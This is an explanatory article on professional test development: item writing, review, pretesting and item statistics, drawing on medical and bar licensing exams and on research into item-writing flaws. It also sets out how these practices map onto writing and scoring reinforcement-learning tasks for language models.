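# Writing and Reviewing AI Training Tasks: What Professional Test Development Offers

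## How a test item is made, and how an AI training task resembles it

Test development is the work of planning, writing, checking and maintaining exam questions. It supports school tests, university admissions and the licensing of doctors and other professionals, and it has its own associations, training courses and published standards. In recent years AI developers have taken up very similar work. They train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. People have to write those tasks and decide how to score them. An unclear question or a wrong answer key can spoil a training task as well as an exam, and test developers have long experience with both problems.

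### The parts of an item

An item is one scored question or task on a test. The multiple-choice item is the most familiar kind, and a small one shows its parts:

> Four tickets cost £12. At the same price per ticket, what do six tickets cost?
>
> A. £14
> B. £18
> C. £24
> D. £72

The question is the stem. The correct answer, B, is the key, and the three wrong options are distractors. A good distractor is the answer an examinee would get by making a particular mistake. An examinee who adds £2 for the two extra tickets gets A, one who doubles the price gets C, and one who multiplies £12 by six gets D. Medical items often open with a description of a patient, and the *‘Bare bones’ multiple choice question item writing guide*, which covers questions about medical images, uses "stem" only for that description and calls the question after it the lead-in.

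The developer of this item uses tickets to measure proportional reasoning. That ability is the construct, the knowledge or ability that the developer intends the test to measure. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the developer must infer the ability from the answers alone. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use.

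That definition comes from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American reference work of the field. The American Psychological Association (APA), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published it jointly since 1966, and the 2014 edition is free to download from their *Open Access files*. A committee of sixteen, listed in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024), is responsible for revising it. Validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of test scores, so the associations call it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test". For example, evidence that a mathematics score places pupils in the right course does not show that the same score is a fair way to judge their teachers.

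An interpretation of test scores can fail in two ways. The test may leave out part of the construct, a problem called construct underrepresentation. This would happen if every item in a test of proportional reasoning concerned ticket prices. Something outside the construct may also affect the scores, a problem called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, if the ticket question is set in a long paragraph of difficult prose, it begins to measure reading as well. Most of the checks an item goes through next guard against one of these problems.

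### From blueprint to retirement

The 2014 Standards, as paraphrased in *A Checklist Evaluating Credentialing Testing Programs* (Cizek, Germuth and colleagues, 2016), divide test development into six steps, and writing the questions is the fourth. The developer first considers what the scores should mean and how people will use them, then specifies the content and format, then the procedures for administration, scoring and reporting. Writers then produce items to fit the specifications. Next the items are screened, and finally the developer develops procedures for scoring responses and evaluating the test as a whole.

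American medical examinations show these steps in unusual detail. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops such examinations, gives a current outline in *What Goes into Making an NBME Assessment* (2026). *Developing Test Content For the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (2009) is fuller but older, and its figures date from that year. It follows an item through the examination (USMLE), which NBME runs with the Federation of State Medical Boards. Both documents are the organisations' own descriptions of their procedure. Cizek and colleagues warn that a programme can satisfy their whole checklist and still do the work badly. For example, it might report how consistent its scores are for every subgroup of examinees, and the figures might be very low.

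An examination starts from a blueprint, a written plan of the content and skills it will cover and the proportion given to each. NBME's measurement specialists write the blueprint with subject experts, and at the same time they decide what conclusions about the learner a score should support. For a licensing examination, the content usually comes from a job analysis, a study of the knowledge and skills that safe practice requires. Programmes typically repeat this study because practice changes. The specifications also set the number and format of the items, and often include statistical targets such as overall difficulty. Each of the USMLE's three parts, called Steps, has its own committee, which reviewed the existing pool of items. These reviews led to new items on topics that had too few.

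More than 400 medical school faculty, physicians and other health professionals now write items for NBME. Its staff train them, since writing a fair question takes skills beyond knowing medicine. In 2009 a new USMLE committee member attended a several-day workshop in Philadelphia and then wrote about 50 items a year, at home or at work, for a small honorarium and a few hours of continuing-education credit.

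NBME's staff next checked that each draft was complete, with its key, its content classification and any picture it needed. An editor then worked on clarity, grammar and style, and looked for technical flaws that might help a test-wise examinee (one skilled at guessing from the form of a question) or make the item hard for reasons unrelated to medicine. The writer received the edited version beside the original, verified the key again, and could dispute the changes. In the rare cases when the writer and editor could not agree, the committee saw both versions.

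The committee met for three days. Authors read their items aloud, the members decided whether to accept, rewrite or delete each one, and the chair graded its quality. Staff later used these grades to choose items for the examination. The acceptance rate was typically 90 per cent or higher. The rate alone doesn't show whether editing had already removed most of the defects or the committee of writers was lenient with its own members' work. An over-generous decision did limited harm, though, because this committee's approval did not yet make an item count towards anyone's score.

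Reviewers also look for content that would offend or disadvantage some examinees. ETS, the American testing organisation behind the Graduate Record Examinations, reports in *Fairness* that its staff formally evaluate every product during development for stereotypes, for racial, ethnic, gender and socioeconomic bias, and for offensive or controversial material. Everyone who writes or reviews its questions is extensively trained to do this.

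Up to this point, all the evidence about an item is expert opinion. The first data come from the pretest, a trial of new items on examinees before the items count towards a score. The USMLE programme mixed new items with scored ones in live examinations without telling examinees which were which, so that they had no reason to treat the two differently. At least 200 examinees answered each item. The College Board, which runs American admissions and placement tests, also hides its trial items in live tests, and it requires a sample that is large enough and resembles the test's intended population. The resemblance matters because an item's difficulty depends on who answers it. Nearly all new doctors may correctly answer a question that most first-year students get wrong, so a pretest on the students would make the item look far too hard.

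Whether the item goes further then depends on two statistics. Difficulty is the proportion of examinees who answer correctly, so a higher value means an easier item. Discrimination is how strongly success on the item correlates with success on the rest of the test. In 2009 a USMLE item generally needed a difficulty between 30 and 97 per cent and a positive discrimination. The College Board also excludes items with poor statistics and items that function differently for different demographic groups.

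An item with acceptable pretest statistics went to a second committee, which checked the quality of the writers' committees' work. A reviewer presented the item, and the committee could approve it for scoring, revise it slightly and order another pretest, return it to the writers for major revision, or delete it. Slightly revised items needed another pretest because even a minor change of wording made the old statistics unusable.

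Approved items enter a pool from which staff assemble forms, the sets of questions that different examinees receive. Staff build the forms to match the blueprint and to be equally difficult. In the USMLE programme, the Step committee checked that no form had too many or too few questions in any content area. NBME's psychometricians, specialists in the statistics of measurement, then work to keep scores comparable across forms and testing dates.

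The Step committee also set the pass mark, with advice from independent panels of experts who had typically never written for the programme. The panels estimated how likely a minimally proficient candidate was to answer each of a set of old questions correctly. As in the pretest, the programme then showed the experts data on how examinees had performed. The experts reconsidered their estimates and judged a new set of questions. The committee weighed the panels' estimates against surveys, trends in performance and the precision of the scores, and it reviewed the pass mark about every three years.

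Approved items are also reviewed again, because medical knowledge changes and a key that was right when the writer chose it can become wrong. The USMLE programme scheduled each live item for a fresh review after three years, so it reviewed about a third of the scored pool annually. NBME tracks changes in how its questions perform as well, and NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) describes periodic reviews that continue until the committees retire a question.

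### What a reinforcement learning task consists of

A training task consists of a prompt, any environment the model acts in, and a means of scoring. The prompt is the instruction the model receives, such as the ticket question with the options removed or a request to repair a faulty program. The environment is whatever the model can act on, such as a folder of source code and a terminal for running commands. A simple question needs no environment.

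The verifier is the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For the ticket question, a few lines of code can compare the model's final answer with the reference solution, 18. For the repair, the verifier may run automated tests on the changed program. Open-ended answers are harder to score because, as with a letter that explains a diagnosis to a patient, there is no single correct text. For these, the task author writes a rubric, which is a list of statements, called criteria, for grading the answer. The criteria for the letter might include "names the diagnosis in plain words" and "says when to seek urgent help". A second model often judges which criteria the letter meets, and a formula turns those judgements into a number.

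The model in training is the policy, and one attempt by it at a task is a rollout. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same policy may solve a task in one rollout and fail in the next, and training systems commonly collect several rollouts per task. Suppose the policy attempts the ticket question eight times and answers 18 in five of them. The verifier gives those five a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0, for an average of 0.625. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make text like the five successful rollouts more probable and text like the other three less probable. It repeats this across a large set of tasks. Let π_θ be the policy with parameters θ, x a task and r(x, y) the reward that rollout y earns on it. Training searches for the θ with the highest expected value of r(x, y),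 over the tasks in the set and the rollouts that π_θ produces.

### Where the two line up

Most parts of a test have a counterpart here, some closer than others.

| In a test | In reinforcement learning | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | Prompt | Close: each poses the problem |
| Materials and testing conditions | Environment | Partial: a model can often alter its environment as it works |
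| Key | Reference solution | Close, for questions with one right answer |
| Distractors | Usually none | Many training tasks ask for an open answer |
| Scoring guide for an essay | Rubric | Close: each lists what a good answer contains |
| Human rater or scoring machine | Verifier | Close in role |
| Score on the item | Reward | Similar number, different use |
| Examinee | Policy | Loose: a test has many examinees, a training run usually has one policy |
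| Pretest | Trial rollouts | Loose: many people answer once each, or one model answers many times |
| Blueprint | Planned mix of tasks | Close, where a developer writes such a plan |

In the pretest row, the proportion correct means different things for examinees and for rollouts. Five correct answers in eight give 0.625 in both cases. With a sample of examinees, that number estimates the share of a population who can answer the item. With rollouts, it estimates how often one policy succeeds at the task, and it gives no information about how other models would do.

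*A Novel Psychometrics-Based Approach to Developing Professional Competency Benchmark* (Kardanova, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) adapts an earlier comparison between developing tests and developing AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for measuring models rather than training them. Test developers generate items, review them, pilot them and analyse the quality of each one. Benchmark developers often collect existing questions or have people write and annotate new ones, then check for errors and for agreement between annotators. They pay less attention to detailed statistics. Kardanova and colleagues want benchmark developers to borrow methods from the testing profession, but say the methods first need significant changes because people and language models arrive at answers by different mechanisms.

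Their subject is measurement, however. A benchmark normally leaves the model as it was, much as an examination is supposed to record a candidate's knowledge without adding to it, whereas a training task is meant to change the model that attempts it.

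## Item-writing rules and the exam studies that tested them

Editors use published rules to check draft exam questions for technical flaws. Many of those rules go back to a 1989 article in which two American testing researchers, Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing, condensed the advice of 46 textbooks into 43 rules for writing multiple-choice items. Universities still give teachers the list, as Pennsylvania State University does in the Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*.

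Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) presented 31 guidelines in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*. They compared the advice in 27 textbooks on educational testing with the results of 27 research studies and reviews published since 1990. They changed some of the advice in the 1989 list. For example, they allow humour in the options where it suits the teacher and the class, which the 1989 list advised against. They also recommend writing as many *plausible* distractors as feasible, instead of as many options as feasible.

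Software that checks exam questions often uses a shorter list from Tarrant, Knierim and colleagues (2006), *The frequency of item writing flaws in multiple-choice questions*. They started with 32 common guidelines, checked them against 250 questions drawn at random from a Hong Kong nursing department's exams, and kept the 19 that those questions broke. A breach of one of these rules is called an item-writing flaw. So the list records which flaws those teachers' questions had, and it doesn't rank them by harm.

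### What the rules ask for, and why

The rules about content tie each item to the blueprint. An item should test one specific, important point and use material that is new to students, because a question that repeats a sentence from the textbook may only measure whether students remember that sentence. Schmauder, Daugherty and colleagues (2025), in *The Art and Science of Item Writing*, give the example of a biology item asking where in a plant cell photosynthesis occurs. Their revision describes a herbicide that disrupts the chloroplasts, where photosynthesis occurs, and asks what will happen to the plant, so students have to use the fact.

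The same group of rules excludes opinions and trick questions. In *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, Haladyna (2022) gives the example of a trick question that asks which country Panama hats come from. He gives the answer as Chile, but the hats come from Ecuador, so the example also shows that an expert can miss a wrong answer key.

Rules about wording are meant to keep reading ability from affecting the score. The vocabulary should suit the students, and the writer should cut details unnecessary for answering the question. Haladyna recalls a licensing test for police officers with long, complicated stems full of irrelevant information, on which candidates did very badly. Vague words such as "often" are a problem because people interpret them differently.

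The stem should state the whole problem. Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, gives an item whose entire stem is "It is correct that:", followed by statements about growth hormone and the proteins that bind related molecules in the blood. Students must judge each statement as true or false, but the scoring treats the item as a choice of one best answer. The rules also discourage negative stems ("Which of these is NOT..."). As Tarrant and colleagues explain, students can misread them, especially when an option contains another negative. Negative stems can also make an item too easy, when a writer anxious to avoid ambiguity makes the false statement so obviously false that everyone finds it.

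Each item must have exactly one best answer, and its options should all be the same kind of thing. If two options name diagnoses and three name laboratory findings, some students can rule out a whole group without knowing the answer. Distractors should come from typical errors, as in the ticket question. "All of the above" rewards partial knowledge, since a student who recognises two correct options can infer that the rest are correct, and one who spots a single wrong option can rule out "all of the above". The complex or K-type format, in which the options are combinations such as "1 and 3" or "2 and 3", has a similar weakness, because a student who knows that one statement is false can eliminate every combination that contains it.

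The last group of rules concerns clues that help a test-wise student:

- The correct option is longer or more detailed than the others, because the writer took care to make it exactly right.
- A word from the stem reappears in the correct option only.
- Distractors contain words such as "always" or "never", which students learn to distrust.
- Some options don't fit the stem grammatically.
- Parts of the correct answer recur across the options, a flaw that Tarrant and colleagues call a convergence cue. A student who picks the option with the most frequently repeated parts will often be right.

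### One item, rewritten

Suppose a science teacher wants to test whether pupils know how altitude affects boiling, and drafts this:

> Altitude
>
> A. never affects boiling water.
> B. lowers the temperature at which water boils, because air pressure falls with height.
> C. is measured in litres.
> D. All of the above.

A pupil who knows no physics can get this right. Option C is absurd, which also rules out D. Option A contains "never", and B is much longer than the others. The stem also contains no question.

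The teacher begins by turning the stem into a question and building parallel options from it:

> Compared with sea level, what are the air pressure and the boiling point of water on a high mountain?
>
> A. Lower pressure, lower boiling point
> B. Lower pressure, higher boiling point
> C. Higher pressure, lower boiling point

This version removes the original flaws and introduces a new one. "Lower pressure" appears twice and so does "lower boiling point", and only option A has both, so the options converge on the key. The cause is that the item asks two things at once. The teacher therefore asks only one:

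> How does the boiling point of water on a high mountain compare with its boiling point at sea level?
>
> A. It is lower.
> B. It is the same.
> C. It is higher.

The options are now in a logical order, and each distractor reflects a real mistake. A pupil who learned 100°C as a fixed fact chooses B, and one who has the effect of pressure backwards chooses C. But the item no longer tests the explanation, which is air pressure. If the blueprint requires the explanation as well as the fact, the teacher has to write another item. An editor who checks only for flaws would not notice that the explanation is missing.

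### What agreement among textbooks can prove

The agreement among 46 textbooks is good evidence of what the profession teaches. It also gives reviewers shared names for defects, which helps them agree. Three judges separately classified the items in Downing's study and seldom disagreed. But agreement between textbooks can't show that students answer differently when a writer breaks a rule. The textbooks also aren't independent, since their authors read one another and often learned from the same people. *Advances in Item Design*, an article on theories of item writing, argues that most knowledge of the craft comes from personal experience or mentors, and that researchers have put far more effort into analysing answers than into how to write questions.

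For decades, textbooks recommended four or five options per question while the research pointed to three. ADEA's *Item-Writing Guidelines/Rules/Suggestions/Advice as Derived from 46 Authoritative Textbooks* (2006), an annotated copy of the 1989 rules, adds a note that recent research favours four to five options. The largest review of that research, published the year before, had favoured three.

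Some rules need no experiment to justify them. If an item has two correct options and the key lists only one, every student who picks the other is scored incorrectly. Tarrant and colleagues found more than one correct answer, or none, in 156 of the 2,770 nursing questions they examined.

### Flawed items in real exams

Teachers often break these rules. Four reviewers found at least one flaw in 46.2 per cent of those 2,770 questions, which a single department had used between 2001 and 2005. The most common flaws were ambiguous wording, negative stems and implausible distractors. Questions from published test banks were about as flawed as those the teachers wrote themselves. Flaws were much rarer in questions that asked students to apply knowledge (18.6 per cent) than in questions that asked for recall (48.9 per cent), though only 248 questions asked students to apply knowledge.

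It is harder to establish whether the flaws matter to students. Downing randomly selected four exams taken by first- and second-year medical students at one American school. Judges who had not seen the students' results classified 100 of the 219 items as flawed under the 2002 guidelines. Downing then scored the flawed and unflawed items as separate tests. Experts had already set a pass mark for every item, so each set of items had its own pass mark.

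| Exam | Flawed items | Average correct, unflawed / flawed | Passing on unflawed items | Passing on flawed items | Passing the whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 of 72 | 75% / 71% | 94% | 89% | 96% |
| B | 26 of 40 | 81% / 74% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| C | 28 of 54 | 73% / 58% | 85% | 50% | 75% |
| D | 19 of 53 | 69% / 69% | 72% | 73% | 73% |

In 102 of the 749 exam results, the student passed on the unflawed items but failed on the flawed ones, and in 30 the reverse happened. Downing concluded that perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of the students tested had wrongly failed because of flawed items. Other writers often repeat this figure, sometimes incorrectly. Tarrant and colleagues give it as a share of the students who failed, which is a much smaller group.

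The figure overestimates the flaws' effect on actual results, because nobody sat an exam made up only of flawed items. On the whole exams, 637 of the 749 results were passes, and on the unflawed items alone 646 would have been, a net difference of nine. Exam C would have had 18 more passes and the other three exams nine fewer between them. Individual students may have moved in both directions within those totals, but the net effect is far below 10 per cent.

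In Exam C, 23 of the 28 flawed items had an unfocused stem, alone or with another flaw, compared with 20 of the 72 flawed items in the other exams. An unfocused stem may therefore do more damage than most flaws. But Downing calls his study non-experimental, and the flawed and unflawed items were different questions on different topics. Teachers may be more likely to write unfocused stems when the subject is difficult.

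None of this was visible in the exams' reliability, the consistency of their scores. After Downing adjusted for the number of items, reliability was higher for the flawed items in three of the four exams. He points out that the usual reliability statistic detects only random error. A confusing format that always handicaps the same students has a consistent effect, which is included in the statistic as if it were good measurement.

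He estimated the size of this systematic error from the correlation between the two sets of scores. Let r be the observed correlation and let a and b be the reliabilities of the two sets. The correlation to expect if both sets were perfectly reliable is

r / √(a × b).

For exam A, the corrected correlation is 0.58 / √(0.67 × 0.63), or about 0.89. It should be 1 if the two sets of items measure the same thing. Downing squares the correlation and subtracts the result from 1 to estimate the share of construct-irrelevant variance, which was about 20 per cent in exams A and B, 41 per cent in exam C and zero in exam D. The method assumes that both sets cover the same content, and any difference in topic would inflate the estimate.

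Flawed items were also a little harder in most other exams. The tables in *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?* cover 773 items. On average, students correctly answered 65 per cent of the unflawed items, 59 per cent of those with a flaw in the stem and 60 per cent of those with a flaw in the options. Discrimination was 0.36 for unflawed items, 0.31 for those with stem flaws and 0.33 for those with option flaws. The differences in difficulty are small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 20 percentage points. In a pharmacy course that Schmauder and colleagues describe, students scored 83.7 per cent on items that followed the rules and 76.3 per cent on the rest.

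Measurement Research Associates simulated Downing's comparison with data from another exam. With a pass mark of 65 per cent for both sets of items, 71 per cent of candidates passed on the unflawed items and 37 per cent on the flawed ones. The pass mark was arbitrary and was not adjusted for item difficulty, so the gap is weak evidence of how pass rates would differ under a properly set standard.

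Tarrant and Ware (2008), in *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, reached the opposite conclusion, that flawed items had penalised the strongest students and had not disadvantaged borderline ones. They compared results on ten nursing exams, in which 47.3 per cent of the items were flawed, with results on hypothetical versions that kept only the unflawed items. Removing the flawed items lowered the pass rate from 94.3 to 90.6 per cent and raised the share of students scoring at least 80 per cent from 14.5 to 20.9 per cent.

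The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Downing compared flawed items with unflawed ones, while Tarrant and Ware compared whole papers with their unflawed items. When Downing's exams are compared the second way, three of the four also show slightly fewer passes on the unflawed items. The unflawed version is also shorter, which may explain part of the result. Percentage scores vary more by chance on a short test, so more students fall below a low pass mark and more score above 80 per cent, even if flaws have no effect.

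### Experiments on the rules

A fair test of a rule gives comparable students the same question with and without the flaw. Pham, Besanko and Devitt (2018) did this in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, with medical students who volunteered for a mock exam. They wrote 100 pairs of items, one flawed and one sound, to test ten kinds of flaw. One version of the exam put 50 flawed items before 50 sound ones, and the other reversed the order.

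Only four of the ten flaws had the effect the researchers predicted. Scores rose when the longest option was correct, when a distractor was implausible, and when eponymous terms (medical names taken from a person) gave a clue to the answer. Scores fell when the central idea was in the options instead of the stem, which fits the result from Downing's exam C. The other six flaws had no significant effect or the opposite of the predicted one. Overall, the flaws changed neither difficulty nor discrimination. This may be because some flaws give the answer away and others obscure it, so their effects can cancel out in an average. If the pairs were evenly divided, there were only ten for each flaw, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

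Wadi and colleagues tested the whole review process at a Malaysian medical school in *The effect of MCQ vetting on students' examination performance* (2014). All the students sat a mock exam of 70 unreviewed multiple-choice questions. Two months later, a random half sat the same questions again, and the other half sat versions that a committee had reviewed and edited. Of the 129 students who took both exams, those with the reviewed questions scored slightly lower the second time, 40.4 against 42.5 out of 70. The researchers concluded that review had not improved examination performance.

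The study is a weak test of review, despite its random assignment. The control group had seen its exact questions before. It also contained more students with unusual entry qualifications, which the researchers suggest as an explanation for its higher marks. The bigger problem is that the researchers treated higher scores as the sign of success. Removing a giveaway improves a question but also makes it harder. To judge the editing, they needed to check whether scores on the reviewed version agreed better with another measure of the students' knowledge.

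*The Impact of item flaws, testing at low cognitive level* (2015) describes medical questions that had been too easy or too hard and had discriminated poorly between strong and weak students. Researchers removed the flaws from 21 of these questions, raised the level of thinking they required, and used them again. They concluded that this kind of revision helps questions discriminate. Because each question changed in both ways, the result can't show how much of the gain came from removing flaws.

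### Three options are usually enough

Researchers have studied the number of answer options about three times as often as any other issue in item writing, according to Michael Rodriguez's *Distractor functioning in modified items* (2014). His 2005 meta-analysis, which pooled 27 published articles spanning 80 years, found that cutting the options from five or four to three had little or no effect on average difficulty, discrimination or reliability. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes his recommendation of "one correct option and two plausible distractors" and his remark that in most cases writers can't produce more than that.

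In real tests, most fourth and fifth options attract almost no test takers. *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* examined three testing programmes and concluded that items seldom have more than three useful options. *Further Evidence Favoring Three-Option Items in Multiple-Choice Tests* summarises earlier comparisons in which three-option versions were slightly easier than four-option versions of the same items and discriminated just as well.

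Three-option items are easier to guess than four-option ones. A student who guesses blindly gets a third of them right on average, compared with a quarter of four-option items. Haladyna thinks the threat from guessing is overrated, and some arithmetic supports him. On a test of 50 three-option items, a student who guesses every answer expects about 17 correct and has roughly one chance in 10,000 of reaching 30. Real students know some answers and guess others, so guessing still adds noise to scores near the pass mark. But three-option items take less time to write, and a test can compensate for the noise by including more of them.

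### Which rules have support

The rules therefore differ a good deal in how much stands behind them.

| Rule | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Put the problem in the stem | Experiment by Pham and colleagues; consistent with one of Downing's four exams |
| Don't let length give away the correct option | Experiment by Pham and colleagues |
| Make distractors plausible | Experiment by Pham and colleagues |
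| Three options are enough | Many comparisons over 80 years |
| Avoid K-type combinations | Many studies, generally unfavourable to the format, according to Downing |
| Avoid negative stems | Textbook advice; mixed results on difficulty and discrimination |
| Avoid "all of the above" and "none of the above" | Textbook advice, less united on "none of the above"; mixed results |
| Have exactly one correct answer | Logic of scoring |
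| List options vertically | Convention, on the ground that it is easier to read |

The three rules with experimental support rest on a single mock exam, so repeating it would help. Mixed results are no reason to ignore a rule. A negative stem takes little effort to rewrite, and rewriting it does no harm even if the original was fine.

Training is the usual remedy for flawed items. Tarrant and colleagues cite a 2002 study of exams at three American medical schools by Jozefowicz and others, in which trained teachers wrote questions of significantly higher quality than untrained teachers did. The study compared the quality of the questions, not what students' scores meant. Teachers who volunteer for training may also write better questions to begin with. Items still need checking after training. Tarrant and colleagues cite Haladyna's estimate that half of the items teachers and test developers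 write will not perform as expected.

### Software that looks for flaws

Checking thousands of questions against 19 rules is tedious, so researchers have used programs and language models to do it. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews 14 reports on the subject. Moore and Diana acknowledge that Moore co-authored five of the reports, including the one that describes the toolkit at the centre of the comparison. They also say that their search was not exhaustive, that they relied partly on AI to screen papers, and that they did not rerun any of the systems.

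The toolkit, SAQUET, applies the 19 rules of Tarrant and colleagues using simple text checks, language-processing software and, for some rules, a language model. On 271 questions it agreed with human experts on 94.13 per cent of decisions. A program that never reported a flaw would have agreed on 93.09 per cent, because the experts marked a flaw in only 356 of the 5,149 decisions (19 per question). SAQUET matched the experts' complete list of flaws for only 38 per cent of questions.

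The F1 score is more informative because it ignores the easy agreements that a question has no flaw. It combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the program reports) and runs from 0 to 1. SAQUET's score varied between subjects and even more between rules. It was between 0.91 and 1.00 for "none of the above", which a program can find by searching for the phrase, but between 0.00 and 0.46 for items with more than one correct answer and between 0.00 and 0.58 for ambiguous wording. Six rules had fewer than ten flawed examples in the whole set, so their scores mean little.

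Language models on their own show a similar pattern. Moore and Diana describe a study of dental questions in which GPT-4 found 12 of the 44 flaws that two experts had identified. It caught all seven duplicates, but only one of 23 off-topic questions and one of six with a wrong or missing answer. Another group sent an item to a human for review when two models gave the same answer and the key gave a different one. This caught about 35 per cent of the defective items, and nearly half of the flagged items were false alarms. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may well do better, but the studies differ too much in their questions and rules for Moore and Diana to say by how much.

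Flags of this kind are somewhat related to student performance. Schmucker and Moore compared automated flags on 7,126 science and mathematics questions with statistics from a platform that served 448,000 students. Questions whose longest option was correct tended to be easier and to discriminate less well, as the rule would predict. But questions with grammatical or convergence cues, which should also be easier, tended to be harder. A model using the flags explained about 22 per cent of the variation in difficulty overall, but only 3 per cent in mathematics. The comparison is observational, and some of the flags must be wrong.

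In another analysis, Moore found that students took 14 to 29 per cent longer on questions with confusing features such as ambiguity or negative wording. Flaws that give the answer away made no significant difference to the time.

Fixing flawed questions is less reliable than finding the flaws. Firoozi and colleagues combined rule checks with a language model to rewrite 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the rewrites free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. In a study of 36 revised health questions, four of its authors preferred the new versions, while ten outside evaluators saw no significant difference overall. Teachers in a German-led study wrote questions with more flaws when they had AI support than when they didn't, although they all did the tasks in the same order and an imperfect program counted the flaws.

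Moore and Diana want trials in which each student answers either the original or the repaired version of a question, plus some shared questions that put everyone's scores on the same scale. They would not count a repair as a failure just because the question became harder, since removing a giveaway clue should make a question harder.

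## Pretesting and item statistics

Even a carefully edited question may be so easy that everyone gets it right, or may have a wrong answer key that nobody noticed. A pretest can reveal both problems.

### Unscored questions in live exams

The Multistate Bar Examination is a 200-question multiple-choice exam that most American states use to license lawyers. *MBE Test Development* (Hill, 2015) describes how the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which produces the exam, tried out new questions. At the time, 190 questions counted towards the score and 10 did not. Every version of the test booklet had the same scored questions but a different set of new ones, so the Conference could try 100 new questions at one sitting. As in the USMLE, examinees could not tell which questions were unscored. Since February 2017 the exam has had 25 unscored questions, a figure that Kane and Southwick (2019)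 confirm.

The Conference made the change to pretest every question before scoring it, according to AALS's *What does increase in MBE pretest questions mean for test takers?*. Deborah Jones Merritt, a law professor at Ohio State University, objected that the practice burdens examinees. New questions are more likely to be ambiguous or too difficult, which pretesting is meant to detect, and an examinee struggling with one doesn't know that it won't count.

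Pretesting also takes a lot of examinees' time. *Predicting Item Survival for Multiple Choice Questions in a High-stakes Medical Exam* (Yaneva, Ha and colleagues, 2020) describes 5,918 items that the USMLE programme tried out between 2012 and 2015. Each nine-hour exam had room for about 40 of them, and an average of 328 examinees answered each item. That comes to about 1.9 million answers, which at 40 per exam took about 48,500 sittings. In the American social work licensing exams, hundreds of test-takers answer each new question, according to ASWB's *The science of measuring competence fairly*.

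### Difficulty and discrimination

Score each examinee's answer to an item as u = 1 if it is correct and u = 0 if it is not. With N examinees, the item's difficulty is

p = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N.

Difficulty alone can't show whether an item is good, because an item that 60 per cent of examinees get right might separate strong examinees from weak ones very well or not at all.

The simplest measure of discrimination is the upper-lower index. The developer ranks the examinees by their total scores, takes the highest-scoring 27 per cent and the lowest-scoring 27 per cent, and compares the two groups. If each group has n members, and U members of the top group and L members of the bottom group answer correctly, the index is

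D = (U − L) / n.

The discrimination index runs from −1 to 1. *Determining Item Screening Criteria Using Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Bashkov and Clauser, 2019) describes the choice of 27 per cent for the upper and lower groups as somewhat arbitrary and traces it to a 1939 article.

Suppose 200 examinees answer the ticket question (four tickets cost £12, so what do six cost?). Each group then has 54 members, and these are their answers:

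| Option | Top 54 | Bottom 54 | Difference ÷ 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. £14 | 4 | 14 | −0.19 |
| B. £18 (key) | 43 | 22 | 0.39 |
| C. £24 | 6 | 13 | −0.13 |
| D. £72 | 1 | 5 | −0.07 |

The index for the item is (43 − 22) / 54, or 0.39. The other rows apply the same calculation to the wrong options, which is called distractor analysis. A useful distractor attracts some examinees, and more weak ones than strong ones, so its value should be negative. All three distractors here do so, though only six people in the two groups chose £72. If nobody had chosen it, the writer could delete it or replace it with an option based on a more tempting mistake. The bar examiners review the distractors too, both individually and as a set.

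The upper-lower index is easy to calculate by hand, but it ignores the 92 examinees in the middle. Most programmes now use a correlation, which takes account of everyone. The item-rest correlation compares success on the item with the score on all the other items:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p)).

Here M₁ is the average score on the other items among examinees who got this item right, M₀ is the average among those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of those scores across all examinees. Suppose 60 per cent of examinees answer correctly and average 32 points on the other items, the rest average 28, and the standard deviation is 6. Then r is (4 / 6) × √0.24, or about 0.33. Psychometricians call r a point-biserial correlation, which is an ordinary correlation in which one variable can only be 0 or 1.

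Some programmes correlate the item with the total score instead. This inflates the correlation, because the total includes the item. In a test of k unrelated items with the same difficulty, each item has a true item-rest correlation of zero but correlates at 1/√k with the total. On a 20-item test that is 0.22, enough to pass a common cut-off. The inflation is small on long tests.

### When discrimination is negative

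Now suppose that the same 200 examinees also answer this item:

> A shirt costs £40 after a 20 per cent discount. What did it cost before?
>
> A. £32
> B. £48
> C. £50
> D. £60

The writer calculated the key in a hurry by adding 20 per cent to £40, and listed B. The results are as follows:

| Option | Top 54 | Bottom 54 | Difference ÷ 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. £32 | 2 | 6 | −0.07 |
| B. £48 (listed as the key) | 12 | 25 | −0.24 |
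| C. £50 | 36 | 14 | 0.41 |
| D. £60 | 4 | 9 | −0.09 |

With B as the key, the index is (12 − 25) / 54, or −0.24, so the examinees who do best on the rest of the test are the least likely to get this item right. Ordinary faults, such as a clumsy sentence or an implausible distractor, usually weaken the relation between the item and the rest of the test and push the index towards zero. An index well below zero means that something is steering the stronger examinees away from the listed answer, and the most obvious candidate is a better answer among the other options. The distractor analysis shows that two thirds of the top group chose £50, which is the correct original price, since a fifth off £50 leaves £40.

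Checking the key first is also practical because reviewers can correct a wrong key and rescore the existing answers, whereas any change to the wording would require another pretest. Here, rescoring raises the index to 0.41.

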